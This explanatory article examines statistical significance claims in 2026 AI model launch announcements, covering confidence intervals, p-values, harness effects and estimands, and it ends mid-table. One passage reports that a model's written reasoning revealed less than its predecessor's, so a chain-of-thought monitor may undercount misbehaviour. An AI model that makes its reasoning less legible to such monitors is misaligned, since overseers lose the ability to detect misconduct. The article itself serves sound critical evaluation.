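# Statistical significance claims in frontier model release announcements

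## What a release announcement claims and how such claims are tested

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes an announcement comparing the model with its predecessor and its competitors. Most of the evidence is scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items. A run is one attempt at an item or one pass through the whole benchmark. A score is typically the percentage of items the model gets right.

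Benchmark scores depend partly on chance. A benchmark has a limited number of items, and a model may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next, so two equally good models will rarely get exactly the same score. Tests of statistical significance estimate how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur if the models were equally good.

### The parts of a release

A release announcement opens with a headline claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September 2026, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that the model acts as its developers and users intend. Further down, it calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. The headline is the claim that news coverage repeats, as Campbell (2026) did the same day on the technology site Engadget in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent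 and aligned model'*. Below the announcement's opening paragraph, charts show Astra leading on all five benchmarks presented.

The full score table is near the bottom of the page. It has 40 rows in nine groups, and six columns: Astra, OpenAI's previous model GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic (Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many cells contain only a dash. Thirteen rows have no score for any other company's model. Of the remaining 27, Astra leads in 21, ties for first in one and trails in five. Neither the table nor the text of the page gives error bars.

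Footnotes can change what a row means. On a benchmark of 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, Astra scores 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold lead. According to a footnote, Sol repeatedly hit a 300-turn limit and reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which would cut the lead to little more than threefold. Another footnote applies to the whole table. Each score is the highest a model achieved at any effort setting, which is the amount of computation the tester tells it to use for reasoning.

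The last part is the system card, a long technical and safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives item counts for many tests, 95% confidence intervals for a few, and a dated log of corrections. For *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate on an internal hallucination benchmark went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in little more than a day. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the card does not give the number of items in that benchmark. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether a change of that size could be due to chance.

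### Five kinds of claim

"The best model for software engineering" is a claim to first place. Supporting it requires a definition of software engineering, a comparison with every serious rival on the same items and under the same conditions, and an estimate of the uncertainty in the gap between the winner and the runner-up. In the coding group of OpenAI's table, Astra comes first in three of the six rows and trails at least one Claude model in the other three. One of its leads is on the DeepSWE benchmark, where it scores 74.1% against 73.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 73.7% for Opus 5. "Most intelligent" has a similar difficulty, since Astra trails all three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many disciplines. "Most aligned" in the world has the least support in the table, because only one of the six alignment rows includes another company's model.

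Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI writes "our most aligned model", a claim of improvement on a predecessor. This is much easier to check because the developer has both models and can run them on the same items in the same harness (the software, prompts and tools used to run a model and score its answers). The reader then needs the size of the improvement and an interval around it. Astra's improvement on Sol varies widely between tests. Scores rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a life sciences test.

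Equal scores on a small test do not establish that two models are equally capable, because they are compatible with a fairly large true gap in either direction. Establishing parity requires stating, before testing, how large a gap would still count as equal, and then showing that an interval for the difference fits inside that range. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, reported on 9 September that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tie at 53 points in its Intelligence Index and at 62 in its Coding Agent Index. Taken at face value, those results mean that Astra shares the first places that OpenAI claimed for it alone.

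Other claims compare a model with a fixed threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Under this framework, OpenAI judged that Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry, but stays below High in AI self-improvement. A threshold claim needs a threshold that the developer set in advance, a reason to think that the test measures the dangerous capability, and a confidence interval that lies wholly on one side of the threshold. If the claim is that the model has *not* reached the threshold, the upper end of the interval must be below it.

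Small tests make these claims hard to assess. One of the self-improvement tests consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, so Astra's score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 bugs, and each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points. The scoring rule can matter even more than the number of items. On a 60-question test of practical biological knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scores 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. OpenAI took the cautious reading and treated Astra as above the threshold.

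The last kind of claim is that a model misbehaves less often. Serious misbehaviour is usually rare, so the raw counts are more informative than the percentages. OpenAI had both models redo the final step of 54,218 internal coding tasks, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the flags are independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand repetitions. It is harder to establish that the monitor catches misbehaviour equally well in both models. It judged them by their written reasoning, and in OpenAI's own tests Astra's written reasoning revealed less than Sol's. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed, and the counts are not enough to determine how much.

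### Two models and 100 items

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary released with the model, describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to attempts at misuse and "significantly safer" in higher-risk scenarios. It gives no statistical test with either phrase. In ordinary English "significantly" means "by a lot", but its statistical sense is narrower, as an invented example shows.

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 items, and A gets 80 right while B gets 70. The items are a sample from a larger pool of similar items, and a different sample would probably have given different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. Here it is 4.0 points for A and 4.6 for B.

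A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score, which gives 72.2 to 87.8 for A and 61.0 to 79.0 for B. The 95% means that if the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the pool. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against the common misreading that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

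To get a p-value for the 10-point gap, the tester assumes that A and B are equally accurate and calculates the probability that a test of this size would still show a gap of at least 10 points in either direction. That probability is about 0.10 if the two scores are treated as independent. A paired comparison, which compares the models item by item, can be more precise. By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less, so A's lead is not statistically significant.

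The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the models are equally good, so it is not the probability that they are. The calculation makes many other assumptions, and Greenland and colleagues stress that one of them is that nobody chose the result for publication because of how it came out. Reporting the maximum score across effort settings is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

If A's true accuracy is 80% and the other model's is 70%, a test with 100 items would reach significance in only about 38% of repetitions. That figure is the test's power, the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. Raising the power to 80%, a common target in study design, would take about 290 items.

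### Reading error bars

| | Score | ±1 standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 70 | 65.4 to 74.6 | 61.0 to 79.0 |
| Model A | 80 | 76.0 to 84.0 | 72.2 to 87.8 |
| Model A, had it scored 83 | 83 | 79.2 to 86.8 | 75.6 to 90.4 |

Arawjo (2026) complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that developers who draw error bars often make them one standard error long on each side and often leave them unlabelled. A bar of that length captures the true value in only about 68% of repetitions, but viewers tend to assume it almost certainly contains the true value. Coverage is even lower with very few observations, and *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* puts it at 58% for a sample of three. In the example, the short bars for 80 and 70 do not touch. A reader who takes that as proof would conclude that A is better, even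 though equally good models produce such a gap one time in ten.

With longer bars, readers can make the opposite mistake of treating an overlap as a tie. If A had scored 83, its 95% interval would still overlap B's, between 75.6 and 79.0, but the gap would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. A's score is unlikely to be far too high by chance at the same time that B's is far too low, so the uncertainty in the gap is smaller than the two separate uncertainties added together. When both bars have the same length, the bar for the difference is about 1.41 times as long as either one, rather than twice as long. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists shown a chart of this situation judged the overlapping pair to be equivalent.

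According to Greenland and colleagues, two rules of thumb hold if the test of the difference rests on the same assumptions as the intervals. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, p is below 0.05. If one of the intervals contains the other model's score, p is above 0.05. Both versions of the invented example fall between these cases, with p below 0.05 in one and above it in the other, so only a direct test of the difference can settle them. Intervals are still better to publish than significance tests. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals, although many readers remain too sure that the interval contains the true value.

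### Chance error and bias

The example so far covers only chance error, which shrinks as the tester adds items or runs, unlike bias. Suppose the harness stops every attempt after ten minutes, and B is accurate but slow. A score of 70 is then too low as a measure of what B can do, and adding items would only narrow the interval around that number. Whether the score is biased depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the tester wants to estimate, including the system, items and conditions. A score of 70 may be right if the tester wants to estimate how B performs for a customer who also has only ten minutes.

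The Astra launch is an extreme example of how much a score can depend on the test harness. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark for how well a model learns its way around unfamiliar environments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. The announcement's headline figure is 99.9%. Even a carefully calculated error bar around that figure would not have indicated the lower score.

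An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run. Of these, only the variation between runs is noise in the statistical sense. The checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and the scaffold (much the same as a harness) are choices, and a different choice can shift a score consistently in one direction. The shift can also be far larger than a few points, as ARC-AGI-3 shows.

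### What significance leaves open

A statistically significant gap can be too small to matter in practice. With 100,000 items, a score of 80.0% against 79.5% gives a p-value of about 0.005, but few users would notice the difference. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan argued in July 2024 that benchmark gaps of less than 1% mean little because scores are too loosely linked to usefulness in practice. Chan's example was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scored 86.8% on a general-knowledge benchmark of about 16,000 questions, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. If the two scores are independent, that gap is about one standard error of the difference, so it was also too small to distinguish from chance.

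A gap that is not statistically significant can still be real and large. In the invented example, the 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from about −2 points to +22. The data are as compatible with a 20-point lead as with a tie, so "not significant" here means that the test was too small to decide. Several nonsignificant results can also be significant when combined. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with a p-value of 0.10, that together yield a p-value of 0.01. A model that leads narrowly on many independent benchmarks may therefore have stronger evidence in its favor than any single benchmark suggests.

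The same caution applies when a non-significant result favours the developer. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra generally improved on Sol in tests combining text and images, and that a regression on hateful content "is not statistically significant". Astra may still be worse than Sol in this category. To show that it is no worse, OpenAI would have to publish a confidence interval for the change and the largest regression it had decided beforehand to accept.

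## How much uncertainty developers report

Besides the scores, the tests in the previous section require the number of items, to calculate a standard error, and details of how each model was run, to make a fair comparison. An auditor can record these facts on a short form, preferably one for each row of the score table, because a developer may document some benchmarks much more thoroughly than others.

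### A form with six fields

1. Number of items: how many the benchmark has, and whether every model in the row attempted all of them.
2. Number of runs: how often each model attempted each item, and whether the score is an average or the best result.
3. Type of interval: a standard error, a 95% confidence interval or an unlabelled bar.
4. Source of rivals' scores: the developer's own tests, the rival's system card or a public leaderboard.
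5. Effort setting: the level used for each model in the row.
6. Contamination check: what the developer did to find out whether items or answers had reached the model beforehand.

In each field the auditor copies what the developer wrote and notes whether it came from the announcement, a footnote or the system card. If the developer wrote nothing, the auditor enters "not stated" rather than "not done", since the developer may have run a benchmark ten times without mentioning it. The form also needs a date, because developers revise published figures, as OpenAI did with Astra's hallucination rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists a change log first in its contents.

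The GPT-6 Astra announcement gives scores of 64.6% for Astra and 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing tasks. Five of the six fields in the completed form for this result are "not stated": the number of items, the number of runs, an interval, the source of Fable's score and a contamination check. The sixth field, effort, is only half filled, because OpenAI gives just a general note that every score is the maximum at any setting.

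When a developer doesn't report how many runs it averaged, readers can sometimes infer a minimum from the scores. OpenAI's benchmark of recent browser vulnerabilities has 20 items, so a single pass-or-fail attempt at each would give a multiple of 5%. Astra's 39.0% and Sol's two scores, 5.5% and 11.5%, are not multiples of 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs. If every vulnerability got the same number of attempts, ten is the smallest number that yields all three scores, which would correspond to 78, 11 and 23 successes in 200 attempts.

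The same method can help estimate a missing item count. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Astra and the three Claude models score 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8% and 73.2%. These scores match 40, 36, 36 and 30 problems out of 41. Sol's 83.0% does not quite fit, since 34 out of 41 is 82.9%, so 41 is only a good guess at the size of the test.

### Releases from June to November 2026

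Anthropic puts more of this information in its system cards. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5, released in June, gives the default test conditions as maximum effort, default sampling and an average over five trials. Agentpedia lists scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, of 95.0% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. That gap amounts to two and a half issues. Agentpedia adds that Fable 5's safeguards affect its scores because they sometimes route a task to another model, so a small gap may not reflect a difference in ability.

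For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also published standard errors on at least one benchmark. According to Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, they are 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench Science. Fable 5 scored 21.4% on this test and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, a 31-point gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's 12-point lead over Fable 5.1 is less certain. If Astra's standard error is in the same range and the two scores are independent, the lead has a 95% margin of error between 9.7 and 12.5 points. At the upper end of that range, the interval includes zero.

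The same benchmark, Terminal-Bench Science, appears in the November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI believes the model is the best in the world for scientists and cites a 9-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark. With standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on both scores, two equally good models would differ by 9 points or more between one time in fourteen and one time in six. The gain may well be real, and a paired comparison might confirm it, but without one the 9-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks.

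OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and noted that Fable's leaderboard result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The two scores therefore cover different sets of tasks, which matters more if the test is small. If the test had 100 tasks and Fable had solved 59% of the remaining 91, its score on all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 63%, depending on its results on the other nine. That range is wider than the 5.5-point lead.

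Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had appeared a week earlier. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) counts 15 score lines in the launch table, with one of the two Claude models ahead on 13. But *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) notes that seven rows have a dash for GPT-6 Astra or for Gemini 4 Carbon, the model Google had announced on 28 October. It also notes that the cybersecurity and biology scores in Fable's column are from Mythos 5.2, which most customers cannot use.

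Effort settings in that table differ from model to model. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 ran at the "xhigh" setting and Carbon at medium. Fable scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Carbon 41.1%. Anthropic did publish Fable's results at other settings, with the average cost per task:

| Effort setting | Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0 | Cost per task |
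|---|---|---|
| High | 45.3% | $6.72 |
| Xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 |
| Max | 45.7% | $44.70 |

In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Aleinikov (2026) concludes from the last two rows that the model can score worse when it thinks for longer. That may be true, but chance could also explain a drop of 3.4 points. On a test of 200 items, for example, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores of this size would be about 5 points. The same uncertainty applies to the 49.1% in the launch table, which is the highest of the three scores.

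The launch also includes a result from one run. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a form that a computer can check. One success is enough to show that the model can do this, but the accompanying chart also includes Opus 5.5, and comparing the two models' progress requires more than one run of each. Anthropic discloses the number of runs by labelling the chart "a single run per model".

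Rivals' scores are the hardest field to complete. In the Astra table, they come from several sources. The OSWorld 2.0 team produced Claude's scores on that benchmark, a test of computer use. OpenAI ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and named the model that graded the answers. On BenchCAD, a design test, Claude's scores reflect three changes to the benchmark that Anthropic describes in its system card. OpenAI gives no source for rivals' scores in more than half of the 27 rows that include them. For Fable 5, Anthropic took competitors' scores from their published cards without rerunning the tests, according to Digital Applied.

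Careful readers can disagree about who measured a score. Vonk describes every row of the Fable 5.2 table as Anthropic's own measurement. Franzen, citing the system card, reports that laboratories used different tasks for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, which suggests that OpenAI produced the score for its GPT-6 Cyber.

The next table compares the most detailed entries from these releases with some of the least detailed. The Astra entries refer to the announcement, but OpenAI's system card for Astra gives more item counts and a few intervals.

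| Field | Fuller entry | Thinner entry |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Fable 5: 500 on SWE-bench Verified | GPT-6 Astra: given for one row of 40 |
| Runs | Fable 5: average of five by default | GPT-6 Astra: not stated for most rows |
| Interval | Fable 5.1: standard errors on Terminal-Bench Science | GPT-6 Astra: none |
| Rivals' scores | GPT-6 Astra, HealthBench Professional: OpenAI's own tests, grader named | GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench Science: not stated |
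| Effort | Fable 5.2, FrontierCode 2.0: scores and costs at several settings | GPT-6 Astra: maximum at any setting |
| Contamination | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity: two new benchmarks | GPT-6 Astra, academic tests: not stated |

The form has one blind spot that no amount of care can remove: it cannot reveal failed runs that a developer left out.

### Error bars in practice

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo looked at whether and how several organisations draw error bars. Google DeepMind reported results for a mathematics system as accuracy plus or minus a standard error. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, published averages with an unexplained plus-or-minus figure, labelled only as a "range" on its leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, labels its bars as standard errors, but only in two views of its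 interactive chart.

Anthropic had recently begun to include error bars again, with the note "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data at random and recalculating the score. The note doesn't specify whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval, or at what level. Read literally, "within problems" means that Anthropic resampled the runs of each problem and kept the set of problems fixed. The bars would then show how much the score varies from run to run, but omit the uncertainty from testing these problems rather than similar ones.

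Arawjo found only one report that used 95% confidence intervals as error bars. It was by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the bars were so faint that readers could miss them. Arawjo looked informally at charts that had come up on social media and elsewhere, so the review does not establish how common each practice is, but it does show that readers cannot assume error bars always represent the same thing.

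METR has continued to report confidence intervals. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. The summary reports this as a speed-up of 1.8 times, followed directly by a 95% confidence interval.

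Some leaderboards also report uncertainty. On AA-3D, which ranks models on 55 tasks of building interactive 3D scenes, EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2's Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is second with 1,204 and an interval of 1,176 to 1,232. The two intervals do not overlap, so Fable's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 is third with 1,202, well inside Sonnet's interval, so the order of those two is uncertain.

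In Anthropic's launch table, Opus 5.5 scores 1,800 Elo to Fable 5.2's 1,785 on the knowledge-work test AA-Briefcase. If the intervals on that test were about as wide as those on AA-3D, a 15-point gap would not establish which model is ahead, though the AA-Briefcase ratings may be more precise.

Academic papers are not much better at reporting uncertainty. Bean and colleagues, whom Arawjo cites, reviewed 445 papers on benchmarks and found statistical tests in only 16% of them. A developer who copies the reporting style of the paper behind a benchmark will therefore usually publish only an average.

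### What the large audits found

The largest audit so far, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers far more than launch announcements. It uses a system that gathers published results into a common format and flags what is missing. To decide what a good report should contain, the team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from the papers. The team then applied the system to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

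Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed to reproduce the result. These fields cover the sampling settings, maximum answer length, prompt template and use of reasoning. A record that fails this check may still contain some of them. The paper does not list the number of runs or the type of interval among the main settings it checks, so a record could pass without giving readers enough information to calculate a standard error.

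The team also measured how fully each benchmark was documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the fields in the scheme filled in.

In the same collection, all results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs came from a single party, so there were no other party's results to compare them with. This is partly because the collection's 102,000 results can cover less than 3% of the almost 3.7 million possible pairs. The figure also counts obscure and famous models equally, and the share may be lower for the newest models from the largest laboratories. Artificial Analysis and the ARC Prize Foundation, for instance, tested Astra within days of its launch.

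The team compared paired reports, in which a developer and a third party had each published results that could be set side by side. Third parties had filled in the reproducibility fields at a rate of 16.6%, compared with 0.0% for developers. Developers and third parties tend to test different things, so a comparison of all their reports could show a gap merely because third parties prefer benchmarks that are easier to document. Pairing the reports removes much of the difference in what they test.

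The 0.0% is best read as a measure of how often the settings stay with a developer's score when it is copied from its original document, not of how often developers disclose them. Much of the data comes from a community repository, with software that creates records from the output of standard testing tools, which log the settings automatically. A developer's score often appears in a table, with the conditions in an appendix a hundred pages later. Anthropic's default conditions for Fable 5 were on page 253 of the system card, and a record copied from the headline table would contain none of them. For people who see the score on a leaderboard or in a news story, the effect is much the same as if the developer had not disclosed the settings. The comparison also rests on a small part of the collection, since at most 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs have results from more than one party.

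When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Chance explains some of these differences, particularly on small benchmarks, and variation in prompts, tools and effort settings explains some of the rest. The figure does not show whether any organisation was wrong, or which one.

The distinction between developer and outside evaluations is not always clear. The *Evaluation Cards* scheme has a third category for collaborative results, and METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to belong there. METR (2026) worked without payment and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR signed off on the final version. An auditor should record the full arrangement, because it would be false to say the developer did the testing, but calling the evaluation independent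 would hide Anthropic's opportunity to edit the summary.

### Evidence in the developers' favour

Poorly documented scores can still be accurate. Epoch AI found that most of the scores developers reported for their own models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, were close to its own results. This finding carries over less well to tests in which a model works for hours with tools, because they leave more decisions to the tester. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, changing the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

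The launch tables of competing companies offer another check. Both OpenAI and Anthropic published scores on AutomationBench, the test of business workflows:

| Model | In OpenAI's table | In Anthropic's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 19.6% |

The first two rows match to the decimal, which suggests that one company copied the other's numbers or that both used the same source. In the other two rows, each company gives its rival a slightly higher score than the rival gives itself. Neither table shows any sign that its publisher lowered competitors' scores on this test.

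Developers also publish unfavorable results. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that safety results were mixed and that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra announcement that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Such admissions make wholesale concealment less likely, but readers need numbers to judge them, just as they do for favorable claims. Anthropic's summary also says that Mythos 5.1 performed "about as well as Mythos 5" in longer conversations, and the Mythos 5 card calls that model "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour. Readers can assess these claims of parity only by finding the item counts in the body of each card.

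## Establishing which system was tested and under what conditions

Even if a developer states the number of items, the number of runs and the effort setting, readers may not know what a score measures. If a model refuses a task, one tester may record a failure while another lets a second model answer. Their scores can differ and both be correct, because the first measures one model and the second measures two models used together.

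Drug trials have the same problem. In a painkiller trial, some patients will take other painkillers too. Researchers must decide whether they want to know how much pain patients felt with the extra medication or how much they would have felt without it. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which adopts an international guideline, advises companies to settle this before the trial by defining an estimand, "a precise description of the treatment effect reflecting the clinical question". According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used checklist for reporting trials, a proposal to add estimands to the checklist did not reach consensus.

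### From drug trials to model tests

An estimand covers the treatments, the patients, the outcome for each patient, the summary across the group and the handling of intercurrent events. An intercurrent event happens after treatment begins and changes what a measurement means or makes it impossible. Examples are a switch to another drug and the death of the patient. Each part has a counterpart in a model test:

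| Drug trial | Model test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | System: weights and safeguards | Claude Fable 5 with its safety classifiers |
| How patients take it | Harness and effort setting | mini-SWE-agent, high effort |
| Patients | Items | 89 coding tasks |
| Outcome | What counts as success in one run | The finished work passes the task's tests |
| Summary | How runs become one score | Average of five runs per task |
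| Intercurrent events | Refusals, timeouts, crashes, turn limits | Another model takes over after a refusal |

The items also represent a larger pool of tasks, which matters for calculating uncertainty. The factors in the other rows determine what the tester measured on these particular items.

Column headings in a launch table usually name only the model. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, argues that the test is of a whole configuration, including the tools, the stopping rule and the budget. To support a claim about the model alone, evaluators would need to test each model in several harnesses and several models in each harness. OpenAI's table for Astra gives one score per model and benchmark, so its scores apply to configurations rather than to models alone.

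The way success is judged and the way attempts are summarized can change the result as much as the system does. On AgentRewardBench, a test of web agents, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when human experts judged success, but GPT-4o came first when the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged it. In the Astra announcement, Astra scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, with one attempt per task and 99.2% with up to four. The higher figure is relevant to someone who can check four attempts and keep the one that works, but it overstates performance for anyone who has to rely on the first answer.

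### When safeguards interrupt Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, has classifiers that detect requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks in a command-line environment. With five runs per task, that is about 93 of 445 runs. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, Mythos 5 88.0% and Opus 4.8 82.7%.

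The FDA guidance describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Applied to these runs, they ask five different questions:

| Strategy | Question about Fable 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How often does the user get a working result, whichever model finishes? | 84.3% |
| Hypothetical | How often would the model succeed if no safeguard stopped it? | 88.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Composite | How often does Fable 5 succeed without a takeover? | 63.4% to 79.1% |
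| While on treatment | How far does Fable 5 get before a takeover? | Needs a measure of partial progress |
| Principal stratum | How well does it do on tasks that would never trigger a safeguard? | Needs results for each task |

The range for the composite strategy follows from the published figures, assuming that every run either passed or failed. A score of 84.3% means that 375 of 445 runs succeeded. Opus 4.8 took over 93 of the runs, and Fable 5 finished the other 352 itself. If all 93 succeeded, Fable 5 alone had 282 successes, or 63.4% of the 445 runs. If Fable 5 instead succeeded in all 352 of its own, the figure is 79.1%.

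"The model without safeguards" is the hypothetical estimand. Drug researchers usually have to estimate it indirectly, but Anthropic could measure it by running Mythos 5, because the weights are identical. "The model as sold" is harder to define because it depends on where the customer uses it. In the apps, the takeover is automatic, which corresponds to 84.3%. Anthropic's programming interface (API) blocks the request by default and returns a reason. A developer who has not arranged a fallback gets no answer, so the composite figure is closer to what that customer experiences.

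The published scores also give a rough idea of how much the takeovers affected the result. If the classifiers had interrupted runs at random and Opus 4.8 had then succeeded at its usual rate, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%, which is 2.6 points above its actual score. Opus 4.8 may trail Fable 5 by more on tasks that trigger the classifiers, or it may do worse when it starts partway through another model's work. The difference could also be due to chance.

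The FDA warns that two treatments can look more alike once patients in both groups have moved on to other medication. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 raises an extreme form of this problem, because Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of Fable 5's runs. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 1.6 points apart, whereas Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points apart.

Outside testers also had to choose how to handle refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the evaluation company Vals AI published Fable 5's results both with Opus 4.8 retrying the refused questions and with refusals counted as failures. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second, which moved it from second place to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell by only 0.22 points, so a reader who saw only the index would have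 missed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, also compared models on only the tasks that Fable 5 completed without a takeover. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On all tasks, including those with takeovers, the figures were 22.0% and 24.0%.

This kind of selection is risky in a drug trial. The FDA cautions against comparing patients who stopped one drug with patients who stopped the other, because the two groups may contain different kinds of patients. Benchmarks can avoid this problem because every model can attempt the same items. The comparison is fair if all models face the same selected tasks, but the result applies only to work that doesn't trigger Fable 5's safeguards.

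OpenAI mixes several of these estimands in the Fable columns of the Astra table. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI let Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused. On ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym, the scores listed for Fable come from Mythos. Three tests in biology and chemistry have dashes instead of scores because the Fable models refuse most of the questions. OpenAI discloses all of this in footnotes, but a reader who averages a column would combine results for different systems.

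The same distinction affects claims about OpenAI's own models. On OpenAI's internal computer-use safety benchmark, where lower is better, Astra scores 2.4% and Sol 22.0%. With AutoReview, an extra check on the model's actions, the rates are 1.8% and 4.3%. Astra improves on Sol by 19.6 percentage points without the check and 2.5 with it. The larger figure is a better measure of the models' own behaviour, and the smaller one is a better measure of the risk to a customer who leaves the check on.

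When a company uses the treatment-policy strategy, the FDA suggests also reporting how many patients in each group took additional medication. Anthropic did the equivalent for Terminal-Bench by publishing the 20.9% figure. Without it, readers could not have calculated the range for the composite strategy.

### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The widest gap in the Astra launch is the one between 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both harnesses at six effort settings each:

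| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
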